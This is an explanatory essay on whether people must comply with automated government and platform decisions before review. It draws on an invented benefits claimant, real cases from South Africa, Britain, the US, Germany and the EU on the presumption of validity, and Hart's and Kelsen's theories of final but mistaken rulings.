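# Accepting an Automated System's Decisions Pending Review: Legitimacy and Authority

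## Decisions that take effect before anyone has checked them

An automated decision system is software whose output settles, or largely settles, a matter about a person, such as whether she gets a benefit, owes a debt or keeps an account. Some systems apply rules that people wrote, and others apply patterns that a program found in data. Public bodies and companies commonly put the output into effect and examine it later if the person complains. Provisional acceptance means complying with such a decision until someone reviews it, without conceding that it is right. Whether people are obliged to accept automated decisions provisionally is partly a legal question, since courts long ago had to settle how to treat flawed decisions by human officials. It is also a philosophical question about when anyone's say-so gives other people a reason to act.

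### The claimant's letter

In an invented case, a woman on a low wage receives a monthly benefit that tops up her pay. On 1 March she gets a computer-generated letter in which the benefits agency tells her that it overpaid her by $3,000 and will take back $150 a month starting on 1 April. She has kept her payslips, and as far as she can tell the figure is wrong. She can appeal, but that takes five months.

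| Stage | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 25 February | A program compares her benefit record with wage data and computes the overpayment |
| Legal effect | 1 March | The agency issues the letter, and from that day she owes the money in law |
| Challenge | 15 March | She lodges an appeal |
| Review | 15 August | A tribunal examines the case and rules, with power to change the decision |
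| Finality | 15 September | The time for any further appeal runs out, and nobody can reopen the matter |

She owes the money from 1 March, even if the figure is wrong, because of the presumption of validity. Under this presumption, a decision has legal effect until someone sets it aside, which means removing that effect through the proper procedure. The problem of provisional acceptance concerns the period between 1 March and 15 August. By the end of that period, the agency has made five deductions, $750 in all, based on a figure that no person has looked at. If she had missed the deadline for appealing, the decision would have become final without any review.

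An agency can often choose how long to wait before a system's output takes effect, or whether to wait at all. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, looked for claimants who had moved abroad. The Home Office matched airline data against benefit records, and HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. It suspended each payment immediately and sent a letter asking for evidence of residence, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC confirmed 38% of the cases as ineligible. Another 59% proved eligible or were dropped after a check of payroll records, though HMRC had by then let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which may have raised that share. When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it gave families a month to answer before it stopped the money.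 Staff did part of this work, so it was not fully automated, but the families faced the same order of events as the claimant.

### What the agency may want from her

During those months the agency could want the claimant to believe the decision, comply with it, refrain from resisting it, or give up her challenge. Provisional acceptance covers only compliance and non-resistance.

The question of belief is the easiest to separate from the rest. The letter is some evidence that she owes money, but its strength depends on how often the program is wrong, which she cannot know. She can weigh it against her payslips. A parent in the HMRC exercise who had been at home all along was in an even stronger position, and had no reason to doubt that because of a flight record. The airline data recorded intentions to travel, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure, and people who flew out of Northern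 Ireland but came home through Ireland and over the land border could look as if they had never returned. The parent may still have had good reason to answer the letter.

Complying means doing what the decision calls for, such as paying or sending documents. Refraining from resistance requires less. If the claimant told the agency she would not send a cheque and waited for it to collect by lawful means, she would be neither complying nor resisting. Resistance would be something like hiding part of her wages to win back the $150.

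Paying while she appeals is different from giving up the challenge. Her acceptance is provisional only because the appeal is still pending. If an agency treated her first payment as an admission of the debt, paying would mean giving up the challenge, and she would have a sound reason not to pay.

### Commands and changes of position

"Compliance" is an odd word for the claimant's situation, because the agency takes the $150 before the benefit reaches her and asks nothing of her. Some decisions order a person to do something, such as pay a sum, leave the country or stop trading. Others change a person's position without requiring them to do anything, as when a platform closes a user's account, an agency stops a claimant's payment, or a company such as Uber deactivates a driver's login.

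An agency can first demand that someone repay a debt, then collect it by reducing their benefits. CBS News reported in *Social Security overpaid a woman by $35,000* (2026) that the Social Security Administration gave an American 30 days to repay, after which it would halve her benefits while it collected the debt. She can refuse the demand, but the agency doesn't need her compliance to cut her benefits.

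A command works through the person's own choice, so it makes sense to ask why she should obey. A change of position leaves her little to obey. The remaining questions are whether she should put up with it, rather than, say, open a second account under another name, and whether the agency or company was entitled to make it. Automation probably makes changes of position more common relative to commands, because the software that computes a decision often also controls the payment or the account. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) gives the example of a leased car that shuts down when the driver misses a payment, so that the lender no longer has to chase the driver.

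Decisions on online platforms normally take effect before anyone has checked them. Platforms operating in the European Union must report their content-moderation decisions to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, and in a six-month window in 2026 they reported about 3.8 billion. They classed 43% of these, roughly 1.6 billion, as fully automated. The most common restrictions were disabling access to content and removing it, both of which took effect without any action by the user.

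### Who has to defer

An agency may also expect its own staff to go along with the output. Suppose the claimant telephones, and a clerk looks at her payslips and thinks the figure is wrong. Whether the clerk may stop the deduction is a separate issue from whether the claimant should tolerate it, because her reasons for waiting, such as the upcoming appeal, do not apply to an official who could correct the mistake that afternoon.

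In Australian aged care, the official has no such power. Human assessors collect information about an older person, and a tool that the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes as a rules-based algorithm assigns the person a funding level. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the tool in an October 2026 report. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that assessors had no legal authority to replace the tool's result, even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The health department responded that funding is limited and that standardisation distributes it consistently. The Ombudsman did not establish how often the tool's results were wrong, so the size of the problem is uncertain. A Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review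 since the tool became mandatory in November 2025, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* (2026). In many cases, people had asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened, and were given a lower level of support.

Other public bodies defer too, perhaps almost without noticing. HMRC knew that the Home Office's travel data could not establish residence by itself. In its 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs of a continuing job in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had not considered the wider implications. Matches based on Home Office data therefore affected family budgets with less scrutiny from HMRC than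 in the pilot.

The tribunal differs from all of these because its job is to examine the decision. If it began by assuming that the agency's figure was right, the claimant would have waited five months for nothing.

### Power, legality, accuracy, authority, legitimacy

People who argue about such letters tend to confuse several ideas, including power, legality and accuracy. In Lazar's sense, one party has power over another if it can significantly affect her interests, options, beliefs or desires and she cannot do the same in return. The agency plainly has this power over the claimant. Its decision is legal if the law allowed the agency to make it in this way, and accurate if the claimant really received $3,000 too much.

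Practical authority is the standing to give others a reason to do something by telling them to do it. If the agency has it, the claimant has a content-independent reason to comply, one that does not depend on the merits of the decision. Legitimacy is the moral right to exercise power over others. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that those in power hold it rightfully. Institutions depend heavily on this belief, which can exist without the right itself. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that without this belief, people find ways to resist, notably through the courts.

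In Australia, job seekers on unemployment support collect demerit points for missed appointments and job searches, and can eventually lose their payment. Until 2022, officials who found persistent failures without a reasonable excuse had to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then gave officials discretion, which meant someone had to consider the person's circumstances first, but the agencies did not update the computer system to match. It kept cancelling payments automatically, and 964 people lost their income support unlawfully, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Another 45 people received automated cancellations after the head of the responsible department had decided to pause them. The system could cancel payments by itself and may well have counted every missed appointment correctly, but the cancellations were still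 unlawful.

Lazar calls such systems "automatic authorities", meaning automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by largely determining what they may know and have, and which options they face. The word "authorities" does not imply that anyone has a duty to obey. He describes them as systems "whose power over us we have automatically accepted", and he thinks that acceptance needs more justification than good results alone. He argues that when some people have power over others, there is a presumptive objection on grounds of individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, even if the powerful use it well. To answer that objection fully, they must use their power for justified ends, follow proper procedures, and have a right to be the ones who decide.

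The claimant can easily grant the first requirement, since recovering money that people were never due is a reasonable aim. She can still ask how the agency arrived at $3,000 and who chose to let a program decide. Lazar calls the last requirement "proper authority", which concerns who may hold a power within an institution. Proper authority differs from practical authority, since an official could have it without giving anyone a reason to obey.

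### The systems and how common they are

The claimant's letter could come from several kinds of software. In the simplest kind, programmers turn a written policy into code that applies the same fixed rules to every file. Such a program can still go badly wrong where the policy was vague or the form too narrow. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an assessor for state-funded home care who recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee.

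Statistical systems instead use past cases to produce a score or a risk rating. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, gives two British examples in *AI and Public Law* (2025): a Home Office tool that assigned risk ratings to visa applications, and a Department for Work and Pensions algorithm that selected benefit claims for investigation. It may be hard for anyone to work out why such a system gave a particular score. Language models, which generate text, have spread through government offices more recently. *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that Eric Ueland of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told a conference that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large US federal agencies reported giving at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot. An employee who drafts a letter with a chatbot still makes the decision, at least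 as long as she reads the draft critically.

Lazar thinks it often makes little difference which of these technologies is used, because they all raise the same questions about power. The human's role matters more. Sales distinguishes a person "in the loop", who actively decides with the system's help, from a person "over the loop", who supervises without taking part in individual cases, and from a person who is out of the loop entirely. He points out that a public body moving away from the first arrangement has to ask whether it has the legal power to make decisions that way.

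Any count of these systems depends on where one draws the line between helping with a decision and making it. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) reports that US federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them as "high-impact", meaning that the AI is the principal basis for an outcome. For more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation, agencies had not given all the required information about safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals. The figure of 445 probably undercounts the systems that matter here. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test was extremely narrow, and many agencies had relied on it to keep a use off the high-impact list. If a caseworker nearly always confirms a score, an agency could say that the score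 was not the principal basis, even though it largely determined the person's outcome.

In Australia, it can be hard to find out whether an agency uses such systems at all. Services Australia, which pays most of the country's benefits, had over 600 automated processes in October 2024. iTnews reported that when the Australian information commissioner looked at the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so. A person who gets a letter like the claimant's may have no way to tell whether an official or a program calculated the amount.

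## Why the law treats a flawed decision as binding until it is set aside

Judges developed the presumption of validity long before computers, to deal with mistakes by human officials. Under it, the claimant owes the $3,000 from 1 March whether or not the figure is right. South African judges have debated the presumption at unusual length, in cases where officials had clearly made bad decisions.

### A township planned over graves

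In 1957 the Administrator of South Africa's Cape Province gave a landowner permission to lay out a township on a mountainside beside Camps Bay, a suburb of Cape Town. The land held more than twenty graves, many of them belonging to escaped slaves. Two were kramats, the graves of revered Muslims, and thousands of people visited one of them every year. The plans showed none of the graves. One lay in the path of a planned road, and others lay in the middle of a plot intended for a school. Other officials then approved the general plan, opened a township register, and in 1962 announced the township in the official gazette.

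In 1996 a company asked the local council to approve an engineering plan for land it had bought in 1965 and left undeveloped. The council refused, saying that the development rights had lapsed because of missed deadlines. The South African Supreme Court of Appeal decided the dispute in *Oudekraal Estates (Pty) Ltd v City of Cape Town and Others* (2004). Leaving aside the deadlines, the judges found that the Administrator who had given permission to develop the land had either not known about the graves on it or wrongly ignored them, so the permission had been unlawful from the start. They nevertheless held that the council could not simply disregard it. Until a court set the permission aside, it existed in fact and had legal consequences. The judges reasoned that a modern state could not function properly if people could follow or ignore official acts according to their own view of whether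 the acts were valid.

The company did not win either. The judges refused its request for a declaration that its development rights were fully in force, because someone could still ask a court to set the permission aside. Pretorius (2020), in *Oudekraal After Fifteen Years*, reports that the city did ask, and that a court set the permission aside in 2007, half a century after the Administrator gave it.

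In this case a public body wanted to ignore a decision that favoured a private company. The claimant, by contrast, is a private person facing a decision that harms her. The judges said something different about people in her position, which this report covers below with the exceptions.

### An approval given under political pressure

The Constitutional Court of South Africa considered the rule in a harder case, *MEC for Health, Eastern Cape and Another v Kirland Investments (Pty) Ltd* (2014). Kirland had applied to the Eastern Cape health department for permission to open two private hospitals. On 9 October 2007 the head of the department, Mr Boya, decided to refuse, as an advisory committee had recommended. Two days later, before signing the refusal letter, he had a car accident. The provincial health minister, who had no legal role in these decisions, then told Mr Boya's stand-in, Dr Diliza,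 that the refusal looked bad politically and instructed her to approve the applications. She approved them on 23 October.

Mr Boya came back in November and did nothing about the approval for about seven months. In mid-2008 he wrote to Kirland to withdraw it. The only reason he gave was that the area already had too many private hospitals. Kirland sued, and first learned of the political interference in February 2010, when it read the department's court papers. The department argued that Dr Diliza's approval was a "non-decision", which the department could ignore.

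The court rejected this seven to three. Justice Cameron, for the majority, wrote that officials who disregard a colleague's decision because they think it unlawful are taking the law into their own hands. Mr Boya seemed to be in the right, but another official who did the same might have worse motives. People also make plans based on official decisions, and Kirland said its shareholders had spent 15 million rand on land.

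Cameron also argued that only courts may settle whether a decision is lawful. A court that finds a decision unlawful can still decline to set it aside, for instance because someone has relied on it or the challenger waited too long. An official who ignored the decision would take that choice away from the court. Cameron added that South Africa's statute on judicial review lists decisions dictated by an unauthorised person among those a court may set aside, which Parliament would not have needed to do if such decisions had never existed in law. The department could still apply to have the approval set aside, but it had to do so properly and explain its delay.

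Justice Jafta, in dissent, thought the majority was leaving a corrupt decision in place on a technicality. He argued that the Constitution gives a court no choice but to declare unlawful conduct invalid. The court may soften the consequences for people who relied on the decision, but only after declaring it invalid. Kirland had asked the High Court to confirm the approval, so the approval's validity was already in dispute, and the evidence of interference was effectively uncontradicted. Justice Zondo added that the department had in effect asked the court to set the approval aside by seeking a finding that it was "of no force and effect", and that Kirland had had the chance to reply.

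The dissenters disagreed with the majority about what judges should do once they have evidence of a defect; they did not argue that Mr Boya could ignore the approval on his own authority. The majority had a reasonable answer on the facts. Kirland had gone to court to argue about the supply of hospital beds, and the department's lawyer admitted that the department had avoided a separate application because the time limit would have barred it. But the dissenters' argument is stronger when a private person has used the wrong procedure. If the claimant appealed because the figure was wrong, and the agency's papers then revealed a more basic illegality, a tribunal that refused to consider it because she had not raised it would be protecting the agency from its own mistake.

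### Void, voidable and the second actor

English judges long tried to describe unlawful decisions with two words from contract law, neither of which fits well. A void act never has any legal effect, while a voidable act has effect until somebody entitled to do so gets it annulled. If an unlawful decision were simply void, nobody would need to challenge it, yet it stays in force if the time for a challenge runs out or a court refuses a remedy. Lord Radcliffe said in 1956 that an unlawful order "bears no brand of invalidity upon its forehead" and works as well as a lawful one until someone takes the necessary proceedings. But if unlawful decisions were only voidable, it would be hard to explain why a defendant can sometimes escape conviction by showing that the rule he broke was unlawful all along.

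The administrative lawyer Christopher Forsyth proposed a solution, which the judges in *Oudekraal* adopted. On his account, an unlawful act is void in law but still exists as a fact, and other people, whom he calls second actors, may act because of it. Whether a second actor's act is valid depends on her own legal powers. Her act is invalid if the statute requires the first act to have been valid, but it can be valid if the statute requires only that the first act took place. For the officials who approved the township plan and opened the register, it was enough that the Administrator had given permission, since the legislature could hardly have expected a registrar to investigate that permission before opening a register.

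The theory applies naturally to software, where one program's output is often the next program's input. Suppose a payment program deducts $150 from the claimant because her record wrongly shows a debt. If the statute allows the agency to deduct whenever it has issued a debt notice, the deduction could be lawful even though the notice was not. If the statute allows deductions only for money actually owed, the deduction was unlawful from the start. As Pretorius observes, the condition is seldom explicit in the statute, so courts usually have to infer it.

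Courts do not always ask Forsyth's question. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court held that the Prime Minister had unlawfully advised the Queen to suspend Parliament, and that the suspension was therefore void as well. Pretorius notes that the judges did not consider whether the later steps could be valid simply because the Prime Minister had given the advice, even though it was unlawful. The academic Paul Craig defends the result by arguing that the advice and the order giving effect to it were too closely connected to count as separate acts. This seems sensible, but it can be unclear whether two steps are separate acts, as with an agency's debt notice and the deduction that follows a month later.

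### Orders of a court

Judges demand stricter obedience to court orders than to officials' decisions. The UK Supreme Court's *R (Majera) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021) concerned a Rwandan man whom the Home Secretary wanted to deport. In July 2015 an immigration tribunal judge released him on bail and declined to ban unpaid work, so he could keep volunteering in a charity shop. Later that day an immigration officer gave him a notice forbidding both paid and unpaid work.

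When he challenged the ban, the government replied that the bail order was void because the judge had told him to report to his probation supervisor, while the statute required him to appear before an immigration officer. The Court of Appeal agreed, which implied that he had been unlawfully at large for more than three years. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Lord Reed wrote that even if the order was defective, the Home Secretary had to comply with it until a court varied it or set it aside. She had taken part in the bail hearing and could have asked the tribunal to correct the error.

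The rule, which Lord Reed traced to 1846, applies even to orders that a party believes to be void. In one case he cited, a mental health tribunal ordered a patient's discharge and the hospital detained him again. The Court of Appeal held that the tribunal's order was unlawful, but that the hospital had also acted unlawfully by defying it. A majority of the South African Constitutional Court took the same view of court orders in *Department of Transport and Others v Tasima (Pty) Ltd* in 2016.

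Lord Reed was more cautious about administrative decisions. He thought it too simple to say that an unlawful one has no legal effect, and he preferred a flexible approach over a sharp division between valid and void. But he said that different principles govern court orders, and he cited an earlier ruling in which judges refused to treat a minister's directions like court orders. The claimant's letter is not a court order either. If the tribunal rules against her on 15 August, the stricter duty would probably apply to that ruling, at least in England, since the order in *Majera* also came from a tribunal.

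One march led to two US Supreme Court rulings, which together show that people can be entitled to ignore an unconstitutional ordinance and still be bound by a court order based on it. In April 1963 the city of Birmingham, Alabama, obtained an injunction forbidding civil rights leaders, including Martin Luther King Jr., to march without a permit. The state judge granted it without hearing their side. They marched without first asking a court to lift the injunction. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld their convictions for contempt by five votes to four, while accepting that the city's permit ordinance raised substantial constitutional questions. Two years later the court reversed the minister Fred Shuttlesworth's conviction for marching without a permit, because the ordinance had given officials unconstitutionally wide discretion.

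The majority in *Walker* suggested that the outcome might have been different if the injunction had been "transparently invalid", with only a frivolous claim to validity, or if the marchers had gone to court first and met with delay or frustration. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Maness v. Meyers* (1975), where a Texas judge had held a lawyer in contempt for advising his client not to hand over magazines that might incriminate him. The Court began from the rule that people must promptly comply with court orders while they appeal, unless a court suspends the order. But it reversed the contempt finding because a later appeal cannot always undo the harm once someone has revealed information. These cases concern court orders, so they do not establish how an American should treat a letter from an agency.

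### Germany and the European Union

Under section 43 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an administrative act remains effective until the authority withdraws or revokes it, it is annulled, or it expires, but a void act has no effect. Under section 44, an act is void if it has a particularly serious error that is obvious on a reasonable assessment of all the relevant circumstances. Some acts are void whether or not they meet that test, including a written act that does not identify the issuing authority, one that nobody could carry out, and one that requires a person to commit an offence. The section also lists errors that do not make an act void by themselves, such as the participation of an official who should have stood aside.

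A person who receives a void act can ignore it, but if the act is merely unlawful, she usually has about a month to object. If she misses the deadline, she is normally bound by it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union drew a similar line in *Commission v BASF* (1994). The European Commission had fined makers of PVC, a plastic, for running a cartel. A lower EU court declared the decision legally non-existent after finding that its text had changed since the commissioners adopted it and that nobody had authenticated it properly. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that EU measures are presumed lawful, so even irregular ones have legal effects until someone withdraws or annuls them. It made an exception only for extreme cases, where an irregularity is so obviously grave that the legal order cannot tolerate it. The Commission's errors did not meet that test, but they were serious enough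 for the court to annul the decision.

Germany also differs from South Africa on what officials may do about their own mistakes. Mr Boya could not withdraw the hospital approval without going to court, because the legislation gave him no power to do so. A German authority can generally withdraw an unlawful act that burdens someone, even after the deadline for objecting has passed, and the restrictions mainly protect people who have received a benefit. The reasoning in *Kirland* does not justify an agency in keeping a deduction that its own clerk can see is wrong, if the law allows the clerk to correct it. The company in that case had an approval to protect, whereas the claimant would benefit from having her debt withdrawn.

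### The argument these systems share

Judges in these countries rely on roughly the same argument for provisional obedience. It has four premises.

1. Officials will sometimes make unlawful or mistaken decisions, however careful they are.
2. People will disagree about which decisions are the mistaken ones.
3. If everyone acted on their own judgement, nobody could rely on official decisions, and administration would become unworkable.
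4. There is a proper procedure through which people can get bad decisions corrected.

It follows that people should treat a decision as binding until someone uses the procedure to set it aside.

Few would dispute the first premise, for people or for software. The second received its closest scrutiny in the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Merafong City Local Municipality v AngloGold Ashanti Limited* (2016). A municipality had imposed a surcharge on water used by the gold-mining company AngloGold, and in 2005 a national minister overturned it. The municipality's lawyers advised that the minister's ruling was void, so it kept charging and threatened to cut off the mine's water. It may have sincerely believed the ruling was void, but it also gained money by ignoring it. In court it argued that anyone may ignore a decision that is obviously beyond the official's powers. Justice Cameron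 replied that people would then decide for themselves, outside the courts, what was obviously unlawful, with no rules about who gets to decide or how.

This reply is weaker when the error is a matter of simple fact. Two lawyers can disagree in good faith about a minister's powers over water charges, but it is harder to see room for such disagreement when the tax authority believes a parent has emigrated and she still lives in Leeds. The agency might still be unable to tell her from someone who is lying, and that may be the better reason for a rule that does not depend on how certain each person is that the decision is wrong.

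The judges give no evidence for the third premise about how much disobedience an administration can survive. Germany has let people ignore void acts for decades, so the premise cannot justify requiring obedience to every decision, however defective. It is most convincing where others have relied on a decision, as Kirland did when it prepared to open its hospitals. Nobody relies on the claimant's debt in this way. If she alone refused to pay, the agency would be $150 a month short. The worry is what would happen if everyone who felt sure of being right refused, including the many who would be wrong.

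Unlike the other three, the fourth premise is a condition of the whole argument. The first three show that private judgement is a poor way to find and correct errors, but not that a person should put up with an error that nobody will ever correct. The judges seem to recognise this. In *Merafong*, Cameron described the rule as a "provisional brake" on determining whether a decision is invalid, one that does not stop the process permanently. The majority in *Walker* might have excused marchers who had gone to court and met with delay. Lord Reed stressed that the Home Secretary had every opportunity to challenge the bail order.

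A review procedure can exist and still correct very little. AngloGold paid the surcharge under protest from 2007, because losing its water would have been catastrophic, and sued in 2011. In 2016 the Constitutional Court of South Africa sent the case back to the High Court. In a later round, the Constitutional Court recorded AngloGold's complaint that it had won its battle to enforce the minister's decision but obtained only "empty relief", since the municipality would keep the money from later years' tariffs. A mining company can afford to litigate for that long, but someone on a low wage who is losing $150 a month probably cannot, so for her the fourth premise could be false in practice even if a statute gives her a right of appeal.

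### Refusing first and raising the defence later

A person who thinks a decision unlawful can sometimes refuse to comply and argue that it is invalid when the authority brings proceedings to enforce it. Lawyers call this a collateral challenge, because the proceedings are about something else. The leading English case is *Boddington v British Transport Police*, reported in 1999. Mr Boddington was prosecuted under a byelaw for smoking on a train where the railway had put up notices forbidding it. The House of Lords held that he could argue in his defence that the decision to post the notices was unlawful, though the argument failed. Lord Irvine thought it would be contrary to the rule of law to convict someone of breaking a rule that another court might quash the next day.

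The judges in *Oudekraal* accepted this defence for people facing coercion by a public authority. They held that a court has no discretion to refuse it in such cases, because the authority's power to coerce depends on the validity of the original decision. In the township case nobody was coercing the council, so it could not use the defence. In *Merafong*, Cameron later allowed public bodies to raise such a challenge where justice requires it. He criticised the municipality for threatening to turn off the water, but still let it argue that the minister's ruling was invalid.

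Pretorius thinks that lawyers have misread these cases as imposing a general duty to obey every decision until a court sets it aside. On his reading, a private person may disregard a decision that appears invalid on its face, and defend herself if the authority tries to enforce it. Officials generally may not, because their powers come from statutes, and a statute seldom gives one official the power to cancel another's decision. Cameron's judgment in *Merafong* gives this reading good support, stating that the earlier cases "did not impose an absolute obligation on private citizens" to go to court first. Pretorius concedes that the passages about private persons in *Oudekraal* were probably not binding, since the case did not concern one. He also warns that anyone who disregards a decision bears the consequences if the court upholds it.

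Even officials have some room to disregard a decision they believe is invalid before a court sets it aside. In one case Pretorius discusses, a council's speaker adjourned a meeting at which the councillors were due to vote on removing her. They continued without her and voted unanimously to remove her. The Supreme Court of Appeal held that they had not taken the law into their own hands. They had acted at their peril, and would have lost if her adjournment had been valid.

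English courts allow the defence less readily when an authority has addressed a decision to a particular person. Mr Boddington had no reason to challenge the smoking ban until someone prosecuted him for breaking it. In other cases, as Lord Reed noted in *Majera*, judges refused a collateral challenge because the authority had directed the decision at the defendant, who had a clear and ample opportunity to contest it earlier. The claimant's letter was addressed to her and told her how to appeal, so an English court might well refuse to hear the defence.

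A more basic difficulty is that she may never become a defendant. The defence becomes available when an authority has to go to court to enforce its decision. If the agency had to sue her for the $3,000, she could wait for the claim and then dispute the debt. But the agency can take the money from her benefit without suing, just as a platform can close an account. The more software lets institutions enforce their decisions directly, the less useful a collateral challenge is to the people affected, even if no judge or legislator narrows it.

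A traveller can be in much the same position. ENSafrica, a law firm, describes a 2025 South African case in which officials refused entry to a man who held a visitor's visa. He had no practical way to ignore the refusal, and he asked a court to let him in. The officials invoked the *Oudekraal* principle and argued that he should have applied for review instead.

### What counts as obvious in an automated letter

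The German test of a serious and obvious error is the most precise of these exceptions, so it is useful to apply to the claimant's letter. Legislators adapted the statute to automation long ago. An agency that issues a written act automatically may leave out the signature and the official's name, so their absence is not a defect. Some other defects would probably have the following results.

| Defect in the letter | Probable result under German rules |
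|---|---|
| Nothing shows which agency sent it | Void |
| It orders her to bring documents to an office on a date that has already passed | Void, because nobody could comply |
| The debt is $3,000 but a misprint in the payment plan puts the total at $30,000 | Valid, and the agency may correct the slip |
| The program used another woman's wages | Binding until set aside |
| The program applied a rule that the legislature had repealed | Binding until set aside |

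The table is discouraging for the claimant because the defects that make the letter void, though mostly visible on paper, are fairly rare. More likely mistakes, such as wrong data or an outdated rule, can't be seen in the letter, because the program words it the same way whether the figure is right or wrong. A human official who had lost the file or misunderstood the case might have written something odd that hinted at the mistake.

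Under the German test, the defect must be obvious to a reasonable observer, regardless of what the claimant knows. She can see from her payslips that the figure is wrong, but an observer who had only the letter could not. She would have a better argument if the error were plain from the agency's own records, for instance if it claimed to have overpaid her $3,000 in a year when it had paid her only $2,000. Even then, a court might treat this as an ordinary miscalculation that she had to challenge in time. An agency would have little excuse for sending out such impossible figures, because it could easily program its system to catch them.

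The Australian job seekers whose payments a computer cancelled unlawfully were worse off. No official had considered their circumstances, which was a serious defect, but a job seeker who had missed several appointments and then received a cancellation notice would have had no way of knowing that. An exception for obvious errors would not have helped most of them, because they would first have had to find out how the agency made its decision.

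## How a ruling can be final and still be wrong

Suppose the tribunal misreads one of the claimant's payslips and upholds the debt on 15 August. If she lets the further deadline of 15 September pass, the ruling becomes final. The agency keeps the $750 it has already deducted and collects the other $2,250, although it never overpaid her. The ruling seems both final and wrong. Some lawyers have doubted this, arguing that once nobody can overturn a ruling, there is nothing left for it to be wrong about.

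### The official scorer

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered them in *The Concept of Law* (1961) by comparing a court to the scorer in a game. At first the players keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule. They usually agree, but sometimes they cannot resolve a dispute, so they appoint a scorer and make his rulings final. A player can still work out the score for herself, but her opinion no longer settles anything. The scoring rule is the same as before, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as well as he can. If he fails to count a goal that everyone else saw, his ruling is wrong but still final.

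Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to say. That scorer could never make a mistake. The players could not keep track of the score themselves and could only guess what he would announce.

Hart was arguing against the view that the law is whatever the courts say it is. Charles Evans Hughes, later Chief Justice of the United States, once said this of the Constitution. The legal scholars Alexander and Schauer (2000), in *Defending Judicial Supremacy*, object that his remark cannot explain what lawyers do when they argue before the Supreme Court. If lawyers believed it, they could only predict what the judges would say, and would have no reasons to offer them for saying it.

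Hart accepted that judges have to use discretion where a rule is vague, but *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that he thought their discretion fell short of the scorer's in the imaginary game. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* analyses an essay Hart wrote at Harvard in 1956, in which he placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the mechanical application of a rule. For example, an official who has to decide whether a job seeker had a "reasonable excuse" for missing an appointment has some latitude, but she would still be wrong to reject a stay in hospital as an excuse.

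Joseph Raz, a philosopher who had been Hart's student, used the same combination to define courts in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). On his account, a court has a duty to apply existing rules, and its rulings bind people even when it applies them wrongly. A tribunal's mistake about whether the claimant owes $3,000 changes what she has to pay, while the same mistake by her lawyer or anyone else does not.

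Hart also argued that players can put up with an occasional bad ruling and still be playing the same game. But if the scorer ignored the scoring rule often enough, they would either stop accepting his rulings or end up playing a different game. Software can reach that point quickly because a program with a wrong rule makes the same mistake in every case to which the rule applies, whereas a human scorer's mistakes tend to be scattered. The Australian system kept applying an old rule, cancelling job seekers' payments after Parliament had changed the law.

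### Where a mistaken ruling gets its force

Hart's comparison does not explain how a legal system can give force to a decision that breaks the system's own rules. This was especially awkward for the Austrian legal theorists Hans Kelsen and his pupil Adolf Julius Merkl, who pictured law as a hierarchy in which every decision is valid because someone made it in the way a higher rule prescribes. A tribunal gets its power from a statute, and the legislature gets its power to pass the statute from a constitution. On this picture, a ruling that breaks the statute should have no legal force, yet courts and agencies enforce such rulings all the time.

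In the 1920s, Merkl proposed that legal systems also contain rules that allow for error, which he called the *Fehlerkalkül*, or error calculus. The German deadline for objecting to an unlawful act is a simple example, since once it passes, the act has lasting legal force despite its defect. Merkl thought that without any such rule, every departure from the legal requirements would make a decision void.

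Kelsen took the idea further. In his view, as Turhan (2020) summarises it, an unconstitutional statute remains valid until the constitutional court annuls it. Kelsen explained this through what *Between holism and realism* calls "alternative authorization", in which the higher rule tacitly permits the lower body either to follow the prescribed course or to depart from it, at the risk that another body will annul the result. His views on conflicts between rules changed several times, and this part of them is hard to accept. If the statute authorised the tribunal to set the debt at either the right figure or some other one, a tribunal that chose the wrong figure would have done nothing wrong, as in scorer's discretion. Turhan observes that these views could be called realistic or irrationalist.

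It is probably better to separate an official's powers from her duties. The tribunal has the power to set the debt at $3,000 and a duty to set it at zero. In private life, too, a trustee who sells a house in breach of trust can often give good title to a buyer who knew nothing of the trust. The buyer keeps the house, but the trustee has still done wrong and may have to pay compensation. Similarly, an agency could owe the claimant an apology or compensation for a decision that was fully effective while it lasted.

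### Why courts leave mistakes alone

Under the rule of *res judicata*, Latin for "a matter judged", the same parties may not litigate a claim again once a court has finally decided it. Courts make exceptions, for instance when one side won by fraud, but an ordinary mistake is not enough, since any loser could allege one. The rule can also protect the weaker party. If the tribunal had ruled for the claimant, the agency normally could not demand the same $3,000 from her a year later.

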